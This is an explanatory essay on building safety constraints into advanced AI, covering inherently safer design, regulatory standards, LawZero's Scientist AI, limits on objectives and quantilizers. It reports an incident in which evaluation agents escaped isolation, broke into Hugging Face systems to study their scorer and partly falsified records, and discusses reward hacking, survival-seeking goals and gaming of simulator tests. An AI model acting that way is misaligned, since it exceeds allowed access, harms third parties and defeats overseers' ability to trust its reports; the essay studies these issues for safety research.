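# Constraining advanced AI by design, and whether design rules can become standards for developers

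## What is a design constraint on AI, and what is a developer standard?

A design constraint on AI is a limit that developers build into a system's training, its architecture or the interfaces through which it acts. This differs from testing the finished system, setting usage policies or adding monitoring later. Some researchers want advanced AI to have such constraints so that certain catastrophes become unlikely or impossible even if tests miss something. A developer standard is a stated requirement that AI developers have to meet, or that others expect them to meet, because of a law, a technical standard, an agreement or a court's view of reasonable care. A company can adopt a design constraint voluntarily, and a regulator can require a lot of a company without affecting how its product is designed.

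### How training works, and what makes an agent

A large language model starts out as a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, the network receives a passage of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The training program then adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the word or fragment that came next. After trillions of such steps, the network can continue almost any text plausibly, and doing that well requires a lot of knowledge about the world.

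Reinforcement learning follows. The model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model's numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. No one writes the model's aims in code. Developers choose the texts, the tasks and the scoring, then test the model to find out what they have made.

Much of the trouble with AI systems starts with how they are scored. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes reward hacking, in which a system earns reward in a way its developers did not intend. In a well-known case, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets repeatedly and never finished the race. Researchers call the general problem misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system in effect pursues and what its developers and users intend.

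A model on its own only produces output such as text. It becomes an agent when the software around it carries out the actions written in that text, such as running a command or opening a web page, then feeds the result back and lets the model choose the next step. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda from a conference of more than 100 participants, defines an agent as an AI that can plan towards goals, complete multi-step tasks and act on its environment with little or no human oversight.

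AI can cause harm through misuse, where a person directs a system to do harm and it complies, or through loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop a system that is acting against their wishes. These dangers need different remedies because keeping knowledge of pathogens out of a model, for example, hampers a would-be terrorist but does little about an agent that carries on after someone has told it to stop.

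### The Hugging Face incident

From the outside, a harmful act that someone ordered can look much like one that nobody ordered. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) did not identify the model behind the agents but mentioned two possibilities, a commercial model with its safeguards broken or a freely downloadable one with no restrictions. Either would suggest a human attacker. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own. They had been taking a cybersecurity evaluation, and no human had directed them to attack Hugging Face.

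The independent evaluator METR sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked. Many were stuck on impossible tasks. By OpenAI's count, 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from a set of 198 that none of its models had solved.

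The damage was modest. Hugging Face found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models it hosts. The agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI quarantined the model mainly responsible, paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release, and still had its largest planned training run on hold in late August. The company called the episode a "warning shot". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower development, Amodei (2026), the head of rival company Anthropic, reports similar but less severe incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic.

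On a strict definition this was probably not loss of control, because OpenAI began stopping the runs once it noticed. But it noticed only after an alert on 19 July, eight days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI already had monitors that might have caught this sooner. They check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts, but nobody had applied them to these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. One can take this as a case for monitoring everything, which is largely how OpenAI has responded, but it is also a case for designs that stay safe when someone forgets to turn the monitoring on.

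### Building a hazard out

Chemical engineers have argued for half a century about whether to remove hazards or control them. On 1 June 1974 an explosion at a chemical plant near Flixborough, in the north of England, killed 28 people. The plant held a large stock of hot, flammable liquid under pressure, because each pass through the reactors converted only a little of the raw material and the rest was recirculated. In a 1977 lecture titled "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", Trevor Kletz, a chemical engineer at the British company ICI, asked whether plants needed to hold so much. According to AIChE, the American institute of chemical engineers, Kletz thought eliminating hazards where feasible was more effective than relying on safety systems and procedures.

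The usual practice was to identify a plant's hazards and then add equipment to control them. Kletz's *Inherently Safer Plants* contrasts this with an "inherently safer design", which avoids the hazard by using less of the dangerous material, a safer material, the same material in a milder form, or a process without the dangerous step. In fire protection, a water spray is an active measure because someone or something has to turn it on. Insulation is passive, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and not put it back. The inherently safer choice is a material that does not burn. Like the water spray, OpenAI's monitors had to be turned on, and they were off in July 2026, although they worked well in the company's own later tests.

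Ten years after Flixborough, a leak of the toxic chemical methyl isocyanate caused the Bhopal disaster in India. The plant made the chemical as an intermediate and then used it up, and storing it was convenient but not essential. According to Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast*, the worst possible leak without storage would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe, compared with a hundred tons from a tank.

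Kletz called these principles "aims, not panaceas", and added safety guards sometimes prevent disasters. In 2008 a vessel exploded at an insecticide plant in West Virginia and killed two people. It stood close to a tank of the same chemical that had leaked at Bhopal. Murphy and Ackroyd recount in *Flixborough 50 Years On* that the operators had foreseen a possible explosion nearby and had fitted a debris shield and water cannons, which helped to keep the accident from spreading to the tank. Safety engineers therefore use both inherently safer design and added guards, in an order of preference. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies that order to AI, so that developers would eliminate a hazard if possible and otherwise reduce its likelihood or severity, for instance with guardrails on a finished model.

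The idea had reached machine learning by 2016, when *On the Safety of Machine Learning* listed inherently safe design as one of four safety strategies, giving the example of an airship that contains no hydrogen. For software, it made the proposals, modest by present standards, that developers use interpretable models and leave out input data with no causal relation to the outcome. Explaining an opaque model afterwards would not count as inherently safe design, because the explanation is not the rule the model uses. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) finds that AI research still pays too little attention to safety in design.

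There may be a good reason for the neglect. A chemist knows which substance in a tank is dangerous and can drain it, but the danger in a neural network is a goal or skill spread over billions of parameters that also do useful work, and developers have no comparable way to remove it. How far Kletz's principle applies to AI depends a lot on whether developers can avoid creating the dangerous goal or skill during training, or can separate it out later.

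### What the proposals limit

The main proposals differ in the part of the system they restrict.

| Limit on | What the developer would build | Main danger addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | A system that predicts what is true, without training to bring anything about; LawZero's "Scientist AI" is the main example | Loss of control |
| Objective | An agent that still pursues a task, but settles for "good enough" or loses reward for side effects | Loss of control |
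| Response to shutdown | An agent that does not resist correction or shutdown by the people in charge, a property known as corrigibility | Loss of control |
| Permitted actions | A system that acts only where a proof or a quantified assurance shows that it meets a safety specification ("guaranteed safe AI") | Both |
| Hidden reasoning | A model that does its important reasoning in text that people can read | Loss of control |
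| Knowledge | A model that never learned, or no longer has, certain dangerous information | Misuse |
| Overall capability | A model below some ceiling of ability or generality | Both |

The rows on goals and on the objective are easy to confuse. A limit on goals is meant to produce a system that isn't trying to achieve anything, while a limit on the objective is meant to make a system that does have an aim pursue it less hard, or within bounds.

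Some of these are closer to Kletz's ideas than others. A model that lacks a piece of knowledge is an almost literal case of his principle that what you don't have can't leak. Readable reasoning makes a hazard visible but doesn't remove it. That also has a counterpart in Kletz, who recommended translucent plastic storage tanks so that the operator could always see the level without relying on an instrument that might be faulty.

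Other writers draw the boundary elsewhere. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) reserves "safety by design" for alternatives to deep learning, the method behind today's large models, a definition that would exclude several rows of the table. *The Singapore Consensus* points to a more basic ambiguity. A filter that blocks questions about bioweapons could belong to the design or to the controls around it, depending on what one counts as the system. This matters because a company with a legal duty to build safety into its design would have good reason to count the filter as part of it.

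### Three kinds of standard

A design standard prescribes how someone must build a product. For example, *Fall protection systems and falling object protection*, in the online US Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires the top edge of a workplace guard rail to be 42 inches above the walking surface, plus or minus 3 inches, which an inspector can check with a tape measure.

Performance standards set a required result and leave the method open. The US brake standard in the eCFR, for example, requires that a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour be able to stop within 70 metres, but lets the manufacturer choose the brakes. The 70-metre limit would mean little without a defined test, so the standard also fixes the force on the pedal, the grip of the road surface and the number of attempts. The car gets six attempts and passes if it stops within the limit once.

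A process standard prescribes how an organisation must manage risk, but not what design it must use or what result it must achieve. For example, OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, requires plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals to compile written safety information, carry out a process hazard analysis and give employees access to it. Plants must update and revalidate the analysis at least every five years, according to the Teamsters union's guide to the rule, *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals*.

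Real rules mix these types of standard. The guard rail must also withstand a force of 200 pounds, which is a performance requirement. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that studies regulation, describes design and performance standards as two ends of a spectrum with few pure cases. Inherently safer design has mostly entered law through process standards. Murphy and Ackroyd cite Contra Costa County in California, which requires plants to analyse inherently safer options. New Jersey also requires such reviews, but it broadened its definition of inherently safer technology to include the passive, active and procedural controls that Kletz had contrasted with inherently safer design.

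Several scholars of regulation think only process standards are likely to work for AI. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that a design standard would require the regulator to tell firms exactly how to design, train and use their algorithms, and that regulators will almost surely never have the capacity to do so. *Regulating Multifunctionality* (2025) doubts performance standards too, because a general-purpose model has so many uses, and can cause harm in so many ways, that monitoring and enforcement become very hard. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) rejects fixed barriers as unrealistic and proposes rules about how firms manage their risks.

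These arguments are strongest against a single rule for all AI. They are weaker against a narrow rule meant to prevent one specified catastrophe and applied only to the few companies that train the most capable models. Process standards also have a weakness, because a company can review its hazards conscientiously, file the paperwork, and still build the system it had planned.

Any kind of standard can become binding on developers in three ways. A legislature or agency can write it into regulation. A technical standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization, can publish it, though compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. After a harm occurs, a court can also decide what a reasonably careful developer would have done, and other developers take note of the ruling. California has already sued OpenAI over the July incident.

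### Three questions to ask of every proposal

Does the constraint reduce the risk? Can an outsider check that it is there? What does it cost in usefulness?

A constraint can work as intended without lowering the total risk. Murphy and Ackroyd give the example of a solvent with a lower boiling point, which helps prevent a runaway reaction but catches fire more easily. An AI constraint could likewise remove one danger while increasing another, or it could work on today's models but fail on more capable ones.

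Checking a design constraint on AI is much harder than checking a guard rail. A regulator can buy a car and test its brakes, but a constraint built in during training may not be detectable from outside. METR's investigation illustrates the difficulty, even with a cooperative company. OpenAI invited the investigators and could redact non-public information from their report. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents under investigation had falsified parts of the record, though only on a small scale.

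Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), expects trade-offs between safety and performance. For example, agents that explain their reasoning in a form people can read might be slower. The plan proposes improving the safe designs so that they lose less performance. Sometimes a loss remains, and engineers accept it. Kletz describes purifying helium with a bed of cold carbon, which can explode if too much oxygen gets in. Silica gel is less efficient but cannot explode.

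Low cost does not guarantee adoption either. Kletz also describes a compact rotating distillation device that was safer than the usual equipment and could halve the capital cost. Hardly anyone bought it, even within the company that invented it. Distillation equipment was a small part of a project's budget, and managers did not want to risk delaying the whole plant to save a small percentage. AI developers racing to release a model have at least as much reason to stay with the design they know, unless somebody requires them to change it.

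## Can an AI be highly capable without pursuing goals of its own?

The idea of an AI that informs people but leaves them to act goes back at least to 2012. That year Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group that expected powerful AI to be an agent with goals. He suggested "tool AI" as an alternative, with Google Maps as the model. Google Maps works out and displays the fastest route, but it doesn't drive the car, and the user can ignore the route.

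Philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses a similar system, the oracle, which only answers questions. Bostrom thought an oracle with goals could still be dangerous because it could use its answers to manipulate people. He also doubted that a very capable tool would remain a tool. Software that searches widely enough for solutions may have to manage its own search intelligently, and would then start to resemble an agent.

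Much of the early research on oracles dealt with containment, or how to confine a finished superintelligence and still get useful answers from it. Scientist AI is instead an attempt to build a system without goals of its own. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed it as a tool for scientists, a check on AI agents and a safer way to research still more capable AI. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, then founded the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal to build it. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* puts LawZero's initial philanthropic funding at 40 million dollars, and The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports another 300 million Canadian dollars from the governments of Canada and Germany.

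### Where the goals come from

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides agency into intelligence, the range of actions open to a system, and goal-directedness. It defines a goal-directed system as one that favours one outcome over another, all else being equal. A chess engine is goal-directed because it favours winning. A classifier that simply learns to fit its data is not, but it would be if someone artificially gave one class double weight. LawZero wants to keep intelligence, restrict the range of actions and leave out goal-directedness.

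Bengio argues in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that today's models pick up goals at both stages of training. People wrote the training text to pursue their own goals, so a model that imitates the text also reproduces patterns of goal-seeking. Reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever behavior gets the right answer, completes the task or pleases human raters. Staying in operation is what researchers call an instrumental goal, because it helps with almost any task. A sufficiently capable system may therefore behave as if it wanted to survive, although nobody gave it that goal.

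### How Scientist AI would work

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which LawZero released in July, describes the current design. Software would first sort every record in the training data into one of two kinds. Direct measurements, proven results and the outputs of programs that someone has run go in as facts. Everything else goes in as a communication act, a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. A web page from the Flat Earth Society, for example, becomes the true statement that the society published a certain claim, which leaves open whether the claim is true.

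LawZero calls this contextualization. It is meant to let a system learn from human text without learning to talk like its writers. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine someone flooding the internet with claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary model would learn to repeat the claim, and later training would have to correct it. A model trained on contextualized data would mainly learn more about the people who say such things.

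Bengio and colleagues have so far given only a list of requirements for contextualization, not a completed algorithm. This is a large gap because someone would have to apply the algorithm to an enormous body of text. A scientific article, for instance, mixes measurements with its authors' interpretations, often in the same sentence. The design reduces this problem by treating most sources as communication acts when in doubt, but that leaves the system with fewer plain facts to learn from.

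The next component is a neural network called the Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the Predictor returns 0.05. Training pushes these probabilities towards a Bayesian posterior. Bayesian reasoning starts with a prior, which gives a probability to every theory under consideration, and produces the posterior by raising or lowering each probability according to how well the theory accounts for the data. LawZero's prior covers causal theories of the world that can be written as computer programs, and it favours short programs. No computer could calculate this posterior exactly, so the Predictor approximates it. The training objective measures the approximation's error and reaches zero only at an exact match.

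Since most records show only that somebody claimed something, the Predictor must also be trained to judge whether claims are true. A companion model, the Explainer, proposes unobserved facts that might account for a record. If the record is that somebody claimed x, one of these facts must be "x is true". The Predictor assigns each fact a probability, and training adjusts the probabilities so that they explain the data better. If many unconnected sources report that a compound is toxic, the simplest explanation is that it is toxic. Bengio and colleagues expect training to favor such explanations over ones about who says what, but they treat this as an assumption that LawZero has yet to test. When the system answers a question, the Explainer's proposals form a written argument, and the Predictor scores each step.

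The authors call a predictor honest if its answers depend only on the prior and the data, not on the effects those answers might have, so an honest predictor can still be wrong.

### Training that ignores consequences

Most of the case for safety rests on the rule that nothing in the training process may reward, penalise or select a Predictor because of the effects of using its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariance. It excludes reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes. A developer who adopted the rule would also have to give up a milder practice, common among software companies, of releasing several versions and keeping the one that does best. People may add the observed effects of an answer to the data for a new training run, but only as further observations to explain.

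The Predictor can still forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. A seismologist can forecast earthquakes without preferring one outcome, and LawZero wants training to treat the system's effects on the world the same way, as something to predict.

The paper also expresses the property mathematically, as a symmetry. Suppose a counter moves one step left or right along a number line each turn, with probabilities that depend partly on the system's published forecast. Swapping left and right throughout a possible future gives a mirror-image future that was equally likely beforehand. A consequence-invariant predictor must treat the two alike, so it can't use its forecasts to steer the counter towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to steer just as strongly towards −5. It could still hold the counter at 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

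So the mathematical property is weaker than an absence of goals. How much it protects against a particular goal, such as avoiding shutdown, depends on how many symmetries of this kind the world contains, which the paper does not analyse. LawZero also requires the symmetry only in the training process, because an imperfect Predictor will break it through ordinary mistakes. LawZero acknowledges that the property is difficult to certify from a system's outputs. An inspector would have to see the training code and find out how the developer chose between versions.

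### When the guardrail withholds an answer

A truthful answer can still help someone do harm. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether a procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor estimates a 55% chance. Before the user sees this, a surrounding program called the Scaffold obtains two more probabilities: that of harm if the system gives its answer, and that of harm if it gives none. If the first is too far above the second, the user gets only the word "noprediction".

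The Scaffold makes the comparison in log-odds. For a probability of harm p, the odds are p/(1 − p) and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. If answering raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to 1%, the odds rise about tenfold, from 0.001/0.999 to 0.01/0.99, and the log-odds rise by about 2.3. The guardrail would withhold the answer if the threshold were 1 and release it if the threshold were 3.

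| Harm without the answer | Harm with the answer | Rise in log-odds | Threshold of 1 | Threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.7 | Release | Release |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2.3 | Withhold | Release |
| 0.0001% | 0.01% | 4.6 | Withhold | Withhold |
| 30% | 50% | 0.8 | Release | Release |

The last two rows show that the rule is strict about rare harms and lenient about likely ones, because it measures how many times larger the odds become. An answer that adds a hundredth of a percentage point to the probability of a remote danger fails at both thresholds, while one that adds twenty points to the probability of a likely danger passes both. That may be sensible for catastrophes, which designers hope are remote to begin with, but it would be strange for everyday harms.

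Small increases in risk can also accumulate. Ten answers that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.5 would all pass a threshold of 1, but if their effects add up, they raise the probability of harm from 0.1% to about 13%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for the whole period of use, and leave developers to show that the limit on single answers keeps the total below it. They also assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which may not be true for a system that advises a surgeon during an operation.

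### What the safety theorem proves

Training involves chance, starting with the random numbers that fill the network at the outset, so the central result (Theorem 5.26) concerns the probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor is dangerous if its use behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than the overall limit, compared with never answering at all. The theorem applies at every step t of training:

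ν_t(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The left side is the probability that training has produced a dangerous Predictor by step t. The right side depends on sorting all possible Predictors into narrow bands with similar training error. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the networks are still random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a band. As an invented example, if no band starts with more than one dangerous Predictor in a billion, and training multiplies the share by at most a thousand, the probability is at most one in a million.

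The theorem follows almost immediately from its main assumption, that a modest C_bad exists. Within each band, the share after training is at most C_bad times the starting share, and no starting share exceeds R_shell. Averaging over the bands gives the result. How strong the bound is depends on the sizes of C_bad and R_shell, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice.

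They argue that R_shell is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In one example, the Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and to harm 100 users it must let through 100 dangerous replies to each of them. If 1% of Predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^−20000. They offer this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

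The figure of 10^−20000 holds only if the errors are independent. One network makes all 10,000 judgements, so a single misconception, such as treating any gently worded reply as harmless, could produce all the errors together. If the errors always occurred together, the share would be 1% again. The authors count a systematic misunderstanding of this kind as dangerous, but they expect it to be rare because it would clash with the rest of what the Predictor has learned. That expectation is reasonable, but it doesn't support a figure anywhere near that small.

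The argument for a modest C_bad is that training contains no signal pointing towards harm, so only an accidental correlation could favour dangerous Predictors. This argument seems more convincing for an elaborate hidden scheme than for a misconception, because neural networks often learn convenient shortcuts. To test it, the paper suggests training many networks, grouping them by training error, and searching each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute a claim that they are rare, but finding none would not establish it.

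Another assumption is that an ideal Predictor that matched the posterior exactly would be safe behind the guardrail. The theorem does not show this.

Even if all its assumptions hold, the theorem covers only a Predictor that goes wrong in the coordinated way a hidden goal would require. It does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, people who misuse accurate answers, deliberately skewed data, adversarial queries or groups of interacting Predictors. It also excludes harms that the data do not reveal, because it measures danger using the posterior rather than the true state of the world. If nothing in the data suggests that a new compound is poisonous, a perfect Predictor will rate it as safe and the guardrail will let the recipe through. The theorem does not prove that any single action is safe, which is the aim of guaranteed safe AI.

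The July paper proposes several experiments but reports none. In March, Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that the work was under way and that LawZero was evaluating each component as it built it. Be Giant reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. A developer couldn't just convert an existing language model, because the design starts the Predictor from random weights and trains it only on contextualized data, while an existing model has already learned to imitate people.

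### A predictor in a loop

A short program can turn a predictor into an agent. The program lists some possible actions, uses the predictor to estimate which is most likely to achieve a goal, carries that one out and starts again. Bengio and colleagues accept that a system built around the Predictor may be an agent even if the Predictor is not. They reply that the agency would be in the Scaffold, in code that people can read and audit.

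That is a real improvement on a goal spread over billions of parameters, but a goal that people can read can still be a bad one. If the program's goal is a company's profit, and the most profitable plan involves deceiving a regulator, an honest Predictor will correctly report that the plan would work. Only the guardrail could then block the plan, and it is only as good as its definition of harm. The authors say that a definition able to withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think an imperfect one will do, because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis. But a program that searches thousands of plans for one that passes the guardrail is optimising against that definition. The theorem doesn't cover this case, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) lists agentic extensions as current research.

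The Predictor can also be used as an ordinary language model. Asked for the probability of each possible next word in a text, it gives the same kind of output as a chatbot's underlying network. Bengio and colleagues mention this to show that their design gives up none of a language model's expressive power. But somebody with unrestricted access could use it to rebuild the imitator of human text that contextualization was supposed to avoid, so the design's safety depends partly on who controls the interface. Fornasiere and colleagues would restrict access for other reasons, mainly to prevent misuse. They suggest that members of the public could ask only factual questions, and none about how an agent would behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make LSD.

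Sometimes an AI's answer might itself be dangerous. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, a critical forum post, gives the example of a user who asks how to cure cancer and receives a list of steps, one of which is to build an AI agent. The guardrail should catch this if the Predictor expects the agent to do harm, but it won't if the data do not reveal the danger.

### Predictions that fulfil themselves

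Suppose a widely trusted AI announces that a sound bank will probably fail. Depositors withdraw their money, and the bank fails. A training process that rewarded accuracy by checking predictions against later events would favour systems whose predictions cause the outcomes they predict. LawZero compares this to a World Cup player who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game.

Scientist AI would train on a fixed dataset, so no such reward would arise. The developers would also train the Predictor to answer what-if questions, such as how likely the bank would be to fail if the system announced a 90% chance of failure. An announcement q is consistent if it stays correct after people react to it, which Bengio and colleagues write as q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)). Here y is the bank's failure, x is the background information, Q is the Predictor's estimate and the "do" term represents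 the act of announcing q.

The bank might have two consistent forecasts, say 2% and 90%. Either would turn out accurate if chosen, and the choice could decide whether the bank survives. The July paper leaves the choice to the Scaffold under a written rule, which may favour the forecast with less predicted harm. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a rule that ignores consequences, such as picking the forecast that commits least about the future. In the bank's case, favouring less predicted harm seems clearly better. It means the system steers events, but people would have chosen the direction and could inspect it.

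Answering the what-if questions correctly is harder. Past data show what happened after the announcements people actually made, but provide little evidence about the alternatives. Fornasiere and colleagues call accurate evaluation of these questions an open problem.

### Goals that emerge anyway

A neural network might develop an internal search process, called an inner optimiser, with a goal that no one rewarded. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a goal would either appear in the Explainer's written arguments, where people could find it, or require the Predictor to misjudge many safety questions in a coordinated way, which the training objective penalises. For this penalty to be effective, developers must include enough safety questions in training.

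The penalty works only on errors made during training, so a network that answered accurately in training and misjudged the same kinds of question later would escape it. The Predictor keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long-running plan harder, but some networks may be able to tell when they are in training. In an experiment by LawZero, language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could often identify the sentence at which researchers had disturbed their internal activity. They could also learn to distinguish random noise from dropout, which developers have used in training to switch off parts of a network. The researchers discuss whether this could help a model detect that it is being trained.

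LawZero's method would not reward a Predictor for exploiting such a signal, so a deceptive Predictor could arise only by accident. This is better than reinforcement learning, which can reward a model for misleading the scorer. But the network may still contain knowledge that never reaches the Explainer's text, a problem the authors say they have only partly solved.

### Whether agents outcompete tools

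Even if a safe tool is possible, people may not want it. In the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the independent writer Gwern Branwen argues that agents will beat tools for two reasons. The first is that agents are faster and cheaper, so a trading firm that waits for a person to approve every recommendation will lose to one whose software trades directly. The second is that acting makes a system more intelligent, because deciding what to compute, which data to learn from and which experiment to run next are all actions that reinforcement learning can improve.

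The industry has since moved much as Branwen predicted. Bengio says developers now use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason before they answer, and then to use software tools and complete tasks. The difference between these two uses matters for LawZero, because rewarding reasoning that leads to the correct answer to a fixed problem need not reward any effect on the world. Bengio and colleagues would allow a learned component to choose searches and other tool calls, provided that success means a more accurate prediction. Developers may therefore be able to get some of the benefit that Branwen attributes to agents without the danger.

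Learning from its own experiments is harder to fit into Scientist AI's design. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* argues that a system can't work out causes from correlations unless it acts or already has causal assumptions, and that LawZero will always trail laboratories that let their AI explore. This overstates the limits on what a predictor can learn, because the scientific record already contains many experiments. The objection is stronger where nobody has done the relevant experiment. If two theories fit all past observations equally well, Scientist AI would average over them without trying to find out which is right. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that its predictions could be used to design an experiment to decide between the theories, which people would then carry out. That would work, but in a fast-moving field it would be slower than an agent running its own laboratory.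 Training the Predictor on feedback from its own actions would remove the delay but, as the 2026 paper acknowledges, would also bring back the pressure that the design is meant to exclude.

LawZero says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true within the design, since an honest Predictor is both more accurate and safer than a dishonest one. But this does not show that a Predictor is as useful as an agent to a customer who wants a job done, the kind of customer Branwen's first argument is about.

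LawZero's most practical reply is to supervise agents instead of competing with them. A guardrail only has to judge a proposed action, and checking a plan is often easier than inventing one. Fornasiere and colleagues point to the theory of proof systems, where a limited but trustworthy verifier can make good use of advice from a powerful source that it doesn't trust. This approach suits code and mathematics well, but it may not suit plans to act in the world, because the verifier has to foresee consequences that a more capable agent might understand better. Failing to foresee a danger is an honest mistake, which the theorem doesn't cover. The supervised agents would also keep the goals that their training gave them.

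## Can limits on an AI's objective prevent extreme behaviour?

A less drastic option than giving an agent no goals is to limit how hard it pursues its objective, how far it departs from familiar behaviour, or how far ahead its training rewards it for planning. The reason for these limits is that an objective that works well enough for a weak agent can fail badly for a strong one.

### Why competence can make an objective dangerous

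Suppose an electricity company lets a coding agent maintain the software that runs its grid, and rewards it for keeping outages low and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. A very capable agent could reduce outages by loosening the thresholds, then pass the tests by altering the simulator. Its score would stay high until a catastrophic blackout. An agent that acted at random would be safer, because it would struggle to get any change to the code accepted.

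The example comes from *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, in which Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to prove that such failures are typical under certain conditions. They study consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes and ignore how the agent reached them. In their model, the designer has true preferences, r*, but can give the agent only an approximation, r̂, which is fixed before the agent learns how its environment works. After learning this, the agent chooses the policy (a rule for selecting actions) with the highest expected score under r̂.

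They define catastrophe using two reference points. One is the best that a policy with no information about the world or the designer could do. A robot with random controls, for instance, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The other is what happens when a fully competent agent maximises an arbitrary objective, which they expect to be far worse because the agent would rearrange the world to suit it. A catastrophe is any result below a threshold V† somewhere between the two. Their main theorem gives the least information about r* that r̂ must contain to stay above the threshold:

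I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ ε)

The left side is measured in bits. On the right, ε is roughly the true value of maximising an arbitrary objective, and D is a measure of the distance between V† and ε that grows as ε approaches zero. For the most attainable outcome, p is the chance that a capable agent aiming for it could bring it about, averaged over possible environments. If p is tiny, the designer needs to list about 1/p good outcomes instead of one. Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for the coding agent, describing one outcome might take terabytes and the list might contain millions or billions of outcomes.

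The conclusion is sensitive to these sizes. If V† is 0.5, ε is 0.001 and p is one in a billion (all invented numbers), D is about 4 bits and the theorem requires 4 billion bits, or 500 megabytes. Language models learn from far more text than that, but only some of it contains information about what people want.

A bigger weakness is the assumption that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Human preferences are not like this, since somebody who objects to one blackout will object to the next. A second theorem lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. The argument that p could stay just as small depends on the outcomes in a group being either all attainable or all out of reach, which seems doubtful for broad groups. A capable agent could nearly always reach some future without a blackout, and this greatly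 reduces the information required. So the theorems show how an objective can become harder to specify safely as the agent improves, but they don't establish that real objectives need an impossible amount of information.

The paper's other result, which it calls Goldilocks' Law, is about weakening the agent. The agent now chooses a probability distribution P over policies to maximise

λ × (expected score under r̂) − KL(P ‖ P₀)

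where P₀ is a mixture of the best uninformed policies and KL is a penalty for departing from it. A larger λ means more pressure to optimise. However little information the designer can provide, some objective and some value of λ give a better expected result than the harmless starting point, provided that some of the starting policies would really do better than others. The theorem does not tell a designer how to find that value, or promise that the improvement will be large enough to be worth having.

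### Choosing at random from the best few per cent

Jessica Taylor proposed a more concrete way to limit optimisation, the quantilizer, in a 2016 paper written at MIRI, the successor to the Singularity Institute. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1%, it picks from the best 1% of what the person might do. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, gives the example of an AI told to reduce cancer rates. Causing some other fatal disease would achieve this, but a person would be very unlikely to do it, so a quantilizer is unlikely to choose it.

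The safety bound takes one line to derive. Keeping only the top fraction q of the distribution multiplies the probability of any surviving action by at most 1/q. Hence, for any cost that is never negative,

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base behaviour

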